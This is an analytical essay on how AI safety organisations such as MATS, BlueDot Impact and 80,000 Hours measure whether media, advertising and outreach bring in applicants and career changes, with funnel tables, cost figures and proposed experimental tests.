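A newer breakdown would be useful to BlueDot now that it funds AI safety media. By July 2026, it had given creators more than $200,000 over six months, and it hoped to triple that by the end of the year. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* lists attracting talent among the purposes of such media, but doesn't give the number of applicants from any creator or channel. BlueDot could get these numbers from its application forms, though they would have all the faults of the source question.

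### MATS applications

MATS does not appear to have published a breakdown of its applicants by source. In 2023, it widened its advertising for the summer programme to include a Twitter post and shout-outs on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. Staff expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat, but had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources. This was only an early impression, as applications were still open, and it doesn't include how many viewers applied or got in.

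Much more is available about what happens after people apply. MATS's fellow-selection analysis (2026), dated 10 May, covers five rounds, including summer 2026. It is unsigned and hosted on a general web-hosting service instead of MATS's own site. Its detail suggests that whoever produced it had access to MATS's internal records, and references to an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant suggest that an AI model did part of the work. The counts are more useful than the commentary, because they mostly agree with one another, while some of the conclusions don't match the tables. For example, one page says the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table above it shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

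The 2026 process had three stages. First, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications, and the highest scorers could apply to particular mentors or research groups, which MATS calls streams. Finally, the streams reviewed those applicants and ranked the ones they wanted. The first six rows below come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* and the last row comes from its *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*.

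| Summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Accepted an offer | 108 | 4.9% |

Other descriptions of the process in the analysis round the offers to "about 120" and put the number who reached the third stage at about 600. The page on matching gives 1,059 for the same stage. The two third-stage figures almost certainly count different things. MATS advanced about 600 applicants on their scores, but it also advanced people by other routes. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* lists 133 added because of recommendations for particular streams and 14 added for their results on a coding test.

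The 1,059 probably includes everyone with an application to at least one stream on file, whatever stage MATS recorded for them. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* uses that definition and counts 791 people at the third stage in the empirical track, the largest of the five tracks. The funnel page counts 638 for the same track, based on the furthest stage in each person's record. For the whole pool, 804 is therefore the count that fits the rest of the funnel. The chance of an offer for someone at the third stage is 21% with 600 as the denominator, 16% with 804 and 12% with 1,059.

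MATS's scoring suggests how a newcomer from a video might fare. In the empirical track the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Two people with equal marks on all three kinds of skill could therefore differ by 20% in their final score. Streams ranked 29% of applicants whose scores were in the top fifth and under 1% of those whose scores were in the bottom fifth. An able engineer who only recently became interested in AI safety through a video starts at a disadvantage, even if the video was very good.

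The MATS application form asks for referees, one of two items that come close to asking where applicants came from. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others. These connections may help people get in, or able people may be more likely to have them. Stream reviewers could see the references when they decided. An applicant who knows the subject only through media will usually lack such a referee.

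MATS also asks applicants about earlier AI safety courses and research programmes, which could have shown how many came through BlueDot. But MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that a fault in the form swapped the follow-up questions. People who ticked "research program" got the questions about courses, and the reverse, so the details are reliable only for people who ticked both. The fault didn't affect the number of kinds of previous involvement that people ticked, but that number hardly predicted who would get a ranking. A randomly chosen applicant with a ranking had ticked more kinds than one without a ranking 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%.

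Returning applicants complicate any count by source. About 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, so returning applicants made up nearly half of those ranked (MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*). MATS concludes that streams saw little difference between the two groups once they reached the third stage, but the gap in the empirical track was still large at that stage, with rates of 25.9% for returning applicants and 14.6% for first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have improved since their first attempt, or those who came closest last time may be more likely to reapply.

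A video released in the previous month can't have introduced any of these people to MATS, even if they name it on the form. If a channel sends someone who is rejected at first and accepted a year later, the channel's acceptance rate for the first round will be too low, and the later acceptance may be credited to a different source. To avoid this, MATS would have to keep each person's first answer and use it for their later applications.

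MATS's overall acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who entered the first stage. Among applicants who completed all the stages, the rate was about 7%. The 4.3% is probably the better comparison for the 5.7% who received offers in 2026, because the 2026 denominator also includes people who failed the first screen. This suggests that getting in became slightly easier.

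MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* suggests the opposite. It records 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, including seven duplicates, and 1,454 for the cohort two rounds earlier, which should be summer 2025. Seven per cent of 1,454 is about 102 people, a plausible size for that cohort. On this comparison, the acceptance rate fell from 7% to 5.7%. The rate has clearly declined since 2022 on any definition, but that isn't evidence about the quality of the fellows. MATS encourages people to apply even if they don't meet all its criteria, which lowers the acceptance rate whether or not it attracts better applicants.

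### Extra applicants and fixed places

The funnel formula, in which twice as many course-takers produce twice as many fellows, fails when a fellowship has a fixed number of places. MATS sets the number of fellows for each mentor using its advisers' ratings and recommendations, not the number of applicants. If a hit video had doubled 2026 applications to 4,406, MATS would still have made about 126 offers, though some would have gone to different people, and the offer rate would have halved to 2.9%.

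Places seem to have been scarce that year. Streams ranked 189 people, and 63 of them went on the waitlist. The analysis treats everyone who received an offer or was waitlisted as having passed the mentors' bar, and MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* notes that cohort size limits offers but not rankings. Some of the 63 may have been marginal choices, and some may have received places that others declined. Still, offering more places to the existing applicants might have produced more fellows straight away, which attracting more applicants could not have done.

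An extra applicant can still improve the cohort by taking the place of someone weaker:

value of an extra applicant = chance of getting in × (her value as a fellow − value of the person she displaces)

The size of that difference depends on how unequal the applicants are. Take 2,203 applicants and 108 places, and assume that MATS always picks the best people. Two invented distributions of quality give very different answers:

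| Hypothetical spread of quality | Average value of a fellow | Average gain when a newcomer gets in | Gain as a share of a fellow's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 1 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| Exponential, with an average of 1 (many ordinary applicants, a few far better) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

Suppose a channel sends MATS 100 extra applicants who are as good as the existing pool. About five get in, so the channel gets credit for five fellows in a simple count. But the improvement to the cohort is worth only about 0.12 of an average fellow under the even spread, and 1.2 under the exponential one, which is still only about a quarter of the simple count. Someone who thinks a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work should therefore care more about extra applicants, and about finding unusual ones, than someone who thinks the top 200 are much alike.

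Mistakes in selection reduce the gain from extra applicants, because some of them will displace better people. At MATS, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. These figures understate how informative applications are across the whole pool, because MATS has ratings only for people it accepted. But choosing among the strongest candidates, where an extra applicant makes a difference, seems to involve a lot of guesswork.

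The history of MATS provides a rough test of whether more applicants lead to better fellows. Completed applications rose by about two-thirds between cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, from 878 to 1,454. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in every cohort from 6.0 to 9.0. If the larger pool had greatly improved the fellows, one might expect the ratings to change more. The results are consistent with a small benefit from extra applicants, but the test is weak because mentors may judge fellows against their current peers, and both the mentors and the applicants changed.

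Places can also require specific skills. SPAR, a part-time remote research programme, warns applicants that mentors often look for particular expertise, such as economics or a programming language, so brilliant people without it may not get a role. In autumn 2025 its most popular project drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Another 50 similar applicants from a video would do little for that project, but one suitable applicant may fill an empty place on a project that can't find anybody.

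The calculation leaves out what happens to people outside the programme. An applicant who loses a place to a newcomer may find another way into the field, which is one reason to follow up near-miss applicants. A rejected newcomer may apply again or take a job elsewhere. Assessing newcomers' applications also takes the programme time. BlueDot was rejecting about 85 of every 100 applicants from Rational Animations, and Jones was happy to keep receiving them partly because BlueDot had become more efficient at assessing applications.

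The number of places can also change. A strong pool of applicants might persuade a funder to pay for a larger cohort or a researcher to become a mentor. Whatever attracted those applicants would then deserve some of the credit for the extra places, but showing this would require evidence that applicant numbers influenced the decision to expand.

BlueDot has more room to expand than MATS. In March 2024 the number of facilitators limited its places. Staff had debated whether to accept every good applicant or only good applicants, but the limit had largely decided the question. A programme for teaching fellows has since added places, and by October Jones considered accepting more participants an improvement as long as the standard didn't fall. When BlueDot has spare places, a suitable viewer who applies can add to the number of graduates without displacing anyone. If she then applies to MATS,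 she still has to compete for one of its fixed places.

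## Testing whether advertising and media releases add applicants

An applicant who clicked on an advertisement might have heard about the course from a colleague a week later anyway. An organisation that pays for advertising wants *added* applicants, meaning people who would not otherwise have applied:

cost per added applicant = cost per attributed applicant ÷ share of them who are added

If each attributed applicant costs £200 and one in five is added, an added applicant costs £1,000.

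The usual way to count attributed applicants is with a tracked link, a web address ending in a tag that names the advertisement or video. When someone clicks the link and applies, the website stores the tag with the application. Sponsors of podcasts and YouTube channels often use discount codes instead. A free course has no price to reduce, so applicants have little reason to remember a code. 80,000 Hours gives a free book to people who join its newsletter, and a similar offer could replace the discount if each creator had a separate web address for it.

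Links and codes miss people who search later, as Karin did, and people who watch on a television and apply on a laptop. The advertising platforms keep their own counts, but these can be worse. Twitter's count didn't work at all for BlueDot Impact in June 2024, and Reddit's count was much lower than BlueDot's own, probably because many Reddit users use ad blockers.

Counts from tracked links can also be too high, since someone who has already decided to apply may click an advertisement just because it is the nearest link. One of the audiences BlueDot paid to reach on LinkedIn was people who had already engaged with BlueDot there. Some people working in AI safety told BlueDot they had seen its Twitter and Reddit advertisements. BlueDot took this as a sign that it was reaching the right kind of person, but said it would rather reach people who aren't in the field yet.

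### What BlueDot paid for an accepted applicant

BlueDot Impact first advertised its AI governance course for the August 2024 round. It received more than 1,100 applications, and about 15% of the applicants it accepted came from paid marketing. It reported that LinkedIn's cost per accepted applicant was the second-lowest of four campaigns and that Twitter's had fallen by about 11%, making it the better of two, but it didn't publish the costs themselves.

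Jones did publish costs for the June 2024 alignment course:

| Platform, June 2024 | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | – |
| Blind (a forum for tech workers) | £0.58 | £804.89 | – |

June was presumably the other Twitter campaign. If so, each accepted applicant from Twitter cost about £307 in August. If half of them would have applied anyway, each additional accepted applicant cost £614, and if nine in ten would have, each cost £3,070. BlueDot was trying to reach people outside its existing network, which is a reason to expect that a fair share were additional, but it has published nothing that would narrow this range.

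The June costs also show how much the ranking of advertisements depends on the step being measured. Reddit had the cheapest clicks, but an application from Reddit cost 21 times as much as one from LinkedIn. In August, a LinkedIn advertisement promoting BlueDot's course certificate produced the cheapest clicks and applications but had one of the worst acceptance rates. BlueDot still planned to keep using a version of it with different targeting. These figures don't show whether the ranking would change again among people who finish the course or get a job.

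### 80,000 Hours' paid marketing and its reversal

80,000 Hours spent much more, increasing its marketing spending from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022. The 2022 total included $910,000 for sponsored placements with creators, $1.04 million for free books and $338,000 for digital advertisements. That year, 167,000 people joined its newsletter, compared with 30,000 in 2021. One sponsorship brought in about 18,000.

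80,000 Hours explained in 2023 why it used newsletter signups as its measure. Signups are easy to count, so staff can tell quickly when a campaign isn't working. Subscribers also get regular reminders of the advice, and had spent about twice as much recorded time on the website as other visitors. This is only weak evidence that subscribing makes people read more, since keen readers are more likely to subscribe. Career changes would have been a better measure, but on average they came about two years after someone first heard of 80,000 Hours. The best evidence on them came from a small set of social media advertisements in 2017. Eighteen months later, 70 people who had found 80,000 Hours through the advertisements said it had changed their career plans in some way, and at least one had moved into a career staff were especially excited about.

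Almost all the organisation's measures suggested that the new users were significantly less inclined towards its advice than people who had found it by other routes. The organisation allowed for this in its calculations, which still favoured spending more.

The 80,000 Hours newsletter grew from 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 562,535 at the end of 2024. Over the two and a half years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. It says the results met or exceeded its expectations on average. An impact analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting "particularly promising users" as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

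Both measures can be right, because the subscriber graph doesn't show how many new subscribers are promising users. In 2022, marketing cost about $16 for each new subscriber. As a hypothetical example, if one in 1,000 of them turned out to be a promising user, each promising user would have cost about $16,000. If only one in 10,000 did, each would have cost about $160,000.

80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published the analysis, so its definition of a promising user, its cost per promising user and any comparison group are unknown. In a December 2025 comment on *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*, its Director of Growth wrote that the evidence suggested digital marketing was "perhaps less likely" than other channels to find the people who would most love the advice. The director also gave slow feedback on career changes as a reason for not investing more. The average lag was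 two years, so people who subscribed in early 2023 were only just reaching the point where a change would be expected, and 2024 subscribers were well short of it. The analysis must therefore have relied mostly on the earliest recruits or on intermediate signs of interest, and later results could change its conclusion.

The cut was a rough test of the early measure. In its update on the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported slower newsletter growth and fewer website visits, which it attributed mainly to the reduced marketing. This is some evidence that the advertising had added subscribers, but it doesn't show whether they were promising.

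By May 2026 the marketing team again had a budget of around $2 million a year and hoped to scale up quickly, according to a job advertisement, 80,000 Hours' *[Closed] Open position* (2026). The advertisement doesn't mention the 2025 analysis or explain why spending had risen. The new marketer's duties include checking the results that platforms report against "actual downstream outcomes".

### How far attribution can miss

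Online sellers have run experiments to test whether advertising brings in additional customers. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes experiments at eBay. When eBay stopped paying to appear at the top of searches for its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the unpaid results, so nearly all of those people would have reached eBay without the advertisements.

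eBay then switched off its other Google search advertisements in a random selection of American regions. Sales there hardly changed. A simple regression of sales on advertising had implied a return of more than 4,000%, whereas the experiment put it at about −63%, a loss. The regression went wrong because eBay's spending rose when more people were searching for things to buy, and many of them would have bought from eBay anyway. The advertisements did work on new and infrequent customers, who are the closest equivalent to someone who has never heard of BlueDot.

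Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better data could fix this problem, using 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook. For each experiment, they set aside the randomised control group and estimated the advertisement's effect by comparing people who had seen it with eligible people who hadn't. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user to adjust for differences between the two groups. One method matched people who were about equally likely to see the advertisement. The other used machine learning to model both who saw it and who acted, and removed the differences that these models could explain. They then compared the estimates with the experimental results.

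The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of each outcome.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine-learning estimate | Matching estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method gave a median estimate almost three times too high for early steps and almost five times too high for late ones. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) covers a smaller set of 15 Facebook experiments. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. These errors arise because Facebook chooses whom to show an advertisement partly by predicting who will act on it, using information it doesn't keep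 in a form analysts could use later.

Dividing BlueDot's figures by three or five would be a mistake, though. Tracked links make no statistical adjustment, but they also leave out everyone who sees an advertisement and doesn't click. The errors on Facebook were smaller for campaigns that were aimed at new people, and for campaigns where few people would have acted without the advertising. Most of BlueDot's advertising probably fits both descriptions. Its advertisements to people who had already engaged with it on LinkedIn don't, so their results deserve the most suspicion.

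### Comparing applications before and after a release

For a video, the cheapest test is to compare the total number of applications before and after its release, whatever source the applicants name. This counts people like Karin if the comparison runs long enough.

Suppose a course gets 100 applications a week for four weeks. A video that mentions it comes out on Monday, and the course gets 180 applications that week. On Tuesday, an AI company admits that one of its agents has broken into another company's computers, and the story leads the news for days. Some of the 80 extra applications may therefore be due to the news. To estimate how many, one can look at a similar course that the video doesn't mention. Its applications rise from 50 a week to 80, or by 60%. If the news raised applications to both courses by the same percentage, the first would have received 160 without the video, so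 the video added 20.

Even that figure is uncertain, because the counts are so small that chance alone gives it a standard error of about 26. The video may have added no applicants. If the news would have raised applications to the first course by 40% instead of 60%, the video added 40 applicants. Some viewers may also have applied to the second course, which would make the video look less effective than it was. And some people may have found the video through the news, in which case the two effects can't be cleanly separated.

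Even without any news, applications tend to rise before a deadline, which can be mistaken for the effect of a release. A video may also persuade someone to apply this month who would otherwise have applied in the next round. A rise followed by a dip suggests that the release brought applications forward without adding many.

80,000 Hours reported that new newsletter signups were 212% higher in the month after it launched the second edition of its career guide in 2023 than in the month before. That increase is far too large to be ordinary variation, so the launch very likely added subscribers. But the organisation was also spending heavily on advertising that year, and AI was often in the news, so the figure combines the effects of the guide, its publicity and anything else that changed that month. Total weekly engagement time on the site rose by about 30% over the first six months, which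 is probably a better indication of the lasting effect.

Similarly, traffic to the 80,000 Hours website reached a new high of 1.98 million visitors in the last quarter of 2022, while effective altruism, the movement with which 80,000 Hours is closely associated, was getting unusually heavy press coverage. 80,000 Hours was confident from its internal metrics that its outreach had caused the peak, but it didn't publish those metrics.

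### Withholding advertisements from some regions

A regional test deals with the news, because the news reaches every region. BlueDot could run one like this:

1. Divide the countries or cities where it advertises into pairs that have sent similar numbers of applicants in the past.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which one sees the advertisements.
3. Count all the applications from each place, including those from people who name a friend or a search engine.
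4. Subtract the total for the places without advertising from the total for the places with it.

The last figure estimates how many applicants the advertising added. It needs no tags and no memories, only each applicant's location.

One course may have too few applicants for this test to detect the effect of advertising. Suppose a course gets 1,100 applications and advertising accounts for 15% of them, as it did for accepted applicants in August 2024. If BlueDot advertised in only half the regions, those regions would produce 550 applications. If everyone attributed to advertising applied only because of it, the other regions would produce about 467. The gap of 83 is more than two and a half times its standard error of 32, so BlueDot would probably notice it. If only half of them applied because of advertising, the gap would shrink to about 41, which could easily be chance. BlueDot would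 need to pool about four rounds to detect a gap that small, and probably more, because applications vary between regions for many other reasons. It would also lose some good applicants from the regions where it didn't advertise.

This method suits social media advertising, which an organisation can buy in some places and not others. It doesn't suit a sponsorship that a creator reads out in a video, or a video like *AI 2027*, because people everywhere can watch the same upload.

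### Randomly inviting people to watch

An organisation can choose at random whom to tell about a public video, even though it can't stop others from watching it. As an example with invented figures, suppose 80,000 Hours emails a link to a new video to a random half of 200,000 newsletter subscribers and leaves it out of the other half's newsletter. Three months later, it counts the applications for its advising service from each half.

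| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Watched the video | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Applied | 240 | 200 |

The comparison has to include everyone who received an invitation, whether or not they watched. The invitations added 40 applications and 20,000 viewers, or two added applications for every 1,000 people who watched because of the email. This assumes that the email affected applications only by getting people to watch, so the email shouldn't also advertise the advising service.

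Comparing viewers with non-viewers would overstate the effect, because the people who opened the video were keener to begin with. If 130 of the 240 applicants in the invited group had watched the video, there would be 5.2 applications per 1,000 viewers and about 1.5 per 1,000 non-viewers. The difference of 3.7 is nearly twice the true effect. As with the invitations, Facebook's experiments compared the whole test group with the whole control group, although only 77% of the people in the test groups saw the advertisement.

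Even with 200,000 people, the difference of 40 applications is slightly less than twice its standard error of 21. 80,000 Hours could run a somewhat more sensitive test with its full list. It received 9,444 advising applications in 2024, or about 2,360 a quarter. If they all came from subscribers, which is a generous assumption, each half of the list would produce about 1,180 in three months, and a test would reliably detect an increase of about 12%. If the invitation got an extra fifth of the recipients to watch, the video would have to raise those viewers' application rate by more than half, which a good video might do. The test would have almost no chance of detecting an effect on jobs, because there are far fewer jobs than applications.

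80,000 Hours could have tried this when it announced its first AI in Context video in its newsletter, by withholding the announcement from a random half of subscribers for a few weeks. The video would have lost some early views, which may have mattered to a new channel hoping that YouTube would recommend its work. The result would also have applied only to subscribers, not to strangers on YouTube. To study strangers, an organisation could pay a survey company to recruit people and show the video to a random half of them, but few would apply for anything, so the sample would have to be very large.

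### The tests that organisations have published

No AI risk media organisation appears to have published a regional or randomised test of whether its videos, podcasts or advertisements add applicants. Several run experiments to choose between versions of a cover or advertisement, but these can identify the better version even when neither adds applicants. 80,000 Hours tested alternative covers for its 2026 career guide. BlueDot Impact tested LinkedIn advertisements with and without an "Apply now" banner and judged them by cost per click, which it called a "lossy proxy" for finding great applicants.

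In *Runway till January* (gergo and Dodd, 2025), Amplify, a marketing agency for effective altruism and AI safety groups, reports more than 3,000 "counterfactual" expressions of interest in introductory programmes, but describes no comparison group. It also reports a cost of about $1,700 for a place on MARS, a selective research fellowship in Cambridge, but this is based on one successful applicant and can't be treated as an average. She came from outside the organisers' existing network and was therefore less likely to have heard of MARS otherwise, so it is plausible that she wouldn't have applied without Amplify.

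Amplify's co-founder was more cautious in a comment under *Bella's Quick takes* (2025), writing that the field was "really far" from knowing how to attract the most talent per dollar. Amplify was just starting small tests comparing LinkedIn with Meta, Facebook's parent company, on long-term outcomes. Those tests could show which platform is better value, but Amplify would need a group that saw no advertisements to learn whether either platform adds people.

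According to Gordon and colleagues, several leading platforms let advertisers run randomised experiments at no extra charge. However, a platform can only compare the applications it records, and BlueDot's experience in June 2024 suggests that it would miss many. A regional test looks easier to start with, because it needs only BlueDot's own application forms.

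## How 80,000 Hours counts career changes

Career changes are too rare for such experiments, so 80,000 Hours has mostly asked its users about them. Since 2013 it has collected reports of *plan changes*, which are actual or intended career changes that users credit to 80,000 Hours. Staff have redefined the term several times, so totals from different years often count different things.

### A 20% shift in plans

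Under the first definition, someone had made a "significant plan change" if they became at least 20 percentage points more or less likely to pursue a particular career, cause or next step, and credited 80,000 Hours with the shift. Staff also needed a plausible account of how the shift happened. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* gives the example of someone with a 55% chance of going to medical school and a 45% chance of going to law school. After reading an article on the website, she moves to 75% and 25%, the smallest shift that would count. In practice, staff assumed that anyone who had changed their first choice had met the threshold.

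By the end of 2013, 80,000 Hours had found 107 people who had changed their career plans, 58 of them through a survey and most of the rest through a coaching evaluation and a blog post. The project had cost about £370,000 by then, or about £3,500 per plan change, including the donations staff could have made from better-paid jobs.

Staff also converted these shifts into years of work. If 107 people each shift their plans by 20%, and people make a major career decision every four years, then 107 × 0.2 × 4 gives about 86 years of redirected work, compared with the 13 years the team had put in. This treats a 20% shift in someone's stated plans as a 20% shift in their working time. That is right on average only if people know how likely they are to follow each plan, and few people could explain why they said 55% rather than 65%.

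80,000 Hours thought it had more likely overstated than understated its influence on the 107 people. About a quarter of them knew the staff personally, and some might have made the same career change through other effective altruism groups. 80,000 Hours considered a randomised trial of its coaching but does not appear to have published one.

### Asking users whether their impact rose

80,000 Hours dropped the 20% rule in 2015. After that, it counted a plan change if a user reported that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career and believed that the new one would do more good over their lifetime. According to 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change*, moving from maths to economics within academia would count, as would staying in the same job and giving away an extra 10% of income, but feeling more confident about an existing plan would not.

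Staff had found a 20% shift hard to measure. The old rule also technically covered someone who went from 80% to 100% sure of the same option, although staff never counted such cases. They also said the rule "confused causation with attribution". The new rule recorded only attribution, and staff planned to estimate separately, every year or two, how many of the changes would have happened anyway. That was a reasonable way to divide the work, but it meant that the number they watched from month to month did not account for counterfactual impact.

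80,000 Hours' *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) shows how staff arrived at a total. An annual survey drew 218 responses, and 85 people answered that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their plans significantly. Staff removed 13 whom they had already counted and 18 whose answers were too vague or described only an intention to change later. A quarter of the new "yes" answers therefore failed as soon as somebody read the details. The remaining 54, with 27 from other forms and contacts, brought the total to 188 by April 2015. (The text lists three fewer from the other sources than the table does, which would make it 185.)

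The total reached 453 by the end of that year. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* puts the total at the end of 2014 at 100, fewer than the 107 it had already announced that spring. Staff had withdrawn some cases after learning more, which makes the count more accurate. When people made a second, more valuable change, staff had also moved them into the later year, which makes recent growth look faster than it was.

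### Scoring each change

A plain count treats a student who switches degree course as equal to someone who becomes a full-time AI safety researcher. In October 2015 staff began to give each change a score of 0.1, 1 or 10, and called the sum "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". They added scores of 100 and 1,000 in 2017 and stopped tracking the 0.1s in 2018. These were typical cases:

| Score | Typical change |
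|---|---|
| 0.1 | Moving to a job or degree that builds useful skills, without a clear focus on a pressing problem |
| 1 | Pledging a share of income to effective charities |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI |
| 1,000 | Like a 100, but with roughly ten times the impact |

The score depended on how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much better the new path was than the old one. It also allowed for the chance of failure. In an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours explained that a 10 often went to someone with about a 10% chance of achieving a 100, and a 1 to someone with a 10% chance of achieving a 10. By that logic, someone with a score of 1 might have about a 1% chance of getting the kind of job that scored 100.

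80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports 3,216 career changes by November 2017, before weighting by score. Half of them scored 0.1 and together supplied 6% of the points, while the 100 people who scored 10 supplied 38%. Staff had set a target of tripling the points total that year, but this led them to plan many projects that were better at producing small changes than large ones. They abandoned the target halfway through the year. They also added higher scores because they had come to think some changes scored 10 were worth about 100 times as much as a change scored 1.

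The higher scores made the total depend on very few people. By the end of 2018 it was about 6,000 points, and 21 people accounted for roughly half of them. New points fell from 2,211 in 2017 to 1,713 in 2018, mainly because staff had given one person a score of 1,000 in 2017 and nobody in 2018. Without that person, the annual figure would have grown by around 30%. At the bottom of the scale, the count depended on how actively staff sought survey responses. After they removed several survey appeals from the website, the number of people who filled in an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909, and the number of new career changes scored 1 fell by 23%.

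In a comment on a 2016 fundraising appeal by 80,000 Hours, a donor objected that the organisation claimed credit both when someone left a high-earning job to work directly on a problem and when someone else moved in the opposite direction. Both moves could be improvements if each person found a better fit, but the donor saw no evidence of this. 80,000 Hours replied that most people had come from ordinary careers, and that it gave low scores, or none, to switches between two good options. This answers part of the objection, but staff still have to judge which options are good, and the organisation's career advice rests on the same judgements.

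Counterfactual scores also divide credit badly. The 2018 appendix gives the example of Sally, who gets 49 hours of help from one group and one hour from another. If she needed both, each group can claim her whole career change, but if either would have been enough, neither can claim any of it. Staff had found no better system. The same problem could easily arise when someone watches a video and also talks to a careers adviser.

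Few of these changes were towards AI safety research. The 2016 appeal reports that 46 people with a relevant quantitative degree had switched towards it in 2015 and 2016 because of 80,000 Hours. That is under 3% of the roughly 1,700 changes that the 2017 review lists for those two years. By the end of 2017, staff knew of more than 15 people at graduate school who were aiming for technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, and one of them had published a paper on it.

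### What a second interview found

Staff interviewed the people whose career changes received the highest scores and wrote a case study of each. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, then contacted some of these people and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that some of them described a significantly smaller role for the organisation than the 2018 review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked was half what the review had claimed. When staff applied a stricter standard, five of the 21 changes on record with scores of 100 or more did not meet it.

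Staff concluded that they had too readily believed they had changed the direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism and might have got help elsewhere. They had also miscounted cases where they had only sped up a change. Someone who enters a field two years later usually brings two more years of skills, and the scores hadn't properly allowed for that.

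Cotra's result is more informative than another survey would have been, because the same people gave different answers when asked better questions. But it can't be applied as a correction to every plan change, because she spoke to only some of the people, all of whom had made unusually valuable changes, and their answers were still self-reported.

Her estimate halves the impact, which doubles the cost of each result. 80,000 Hours (2019) reported spending $3.2 million since it began, or about $53,000 per 100 points, although the review itself gives $45,000. Doubling the $53,000 gives about $107,000. Donors and researchers had valued a typical 100-point change at between $1 million and $3 million, so the programme would still have seemed to them worth far more than it cost. However, 80,000 Hours warned that there were significant reasons to think those valuations were too high.

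### Peak years

In 2019, staff replaced the points with two measures. The more ambitious one covers the few changes that they think account for most of the value, and scores them in *discounted impact-adjusted peak years* (DIPYs). As the name suggests, the unit is a year of work at the height of a career, adjusted for the value of the work and discounted if it comes later. In simplified form:

DIPYs = added years of work × productivity relative to the person's peak × value of the work × discount for delay

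Suppose an adviser gets Karin into AI safety two years earlier, when she is half as productive as she will be at her peak. Those two years count as one peak year. One rater considers her job twice as valuable as the job used as the standard and gives her 2 DIPYs before any discount. Another considers it half as valuable and gives her 0.5. Their scores differ by a factor of four because they value the job differently, even though they agree on every fact about her career.

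The staff member who ran impact evaluation until late 2022 considered DIPYs the closest thing 80,000 Hours had to a single measure of success, but didn't trust them enough to use them as one. The scores arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to produce. Raters often disagree with each other and with their own earlier scores. Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which 80,000 Hours' own staff ask people how much 80,000 Hours helped them, and some will give a generous answer out of politeness. Staff can't publish the interviews, so donors can't check the scores. A donor who doubts that AI is dangerous, or who thinks some safety jobs make matters worse, could believe every interview and still put the total at zero or below.

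In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported a net gain of 11 of these top plan changes, after adding 12 and withdrawing one. It thought it had caused fewer plan changes in each of 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Its best guess was that rapid audience growth from 2015 to 2017 had given it a one-time chance to reach a group of people who were easy to help. Because the measure lags so much, staff can use it to learn that something went wrong three years ago, but it is little help in deciding whether to make another video next month.

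### Criteria-based plan changes and the 2022 survey

The other measure from 2019, the *criteria-based plan change*, is less detailed but quicker to rate. Staff also wanted a measure that was more consistent and that donors could understand. Intending to change is no longer enough, as the person must have taken a different job or graduate course and think there's at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. The 2020 review counted 188 of these changes.

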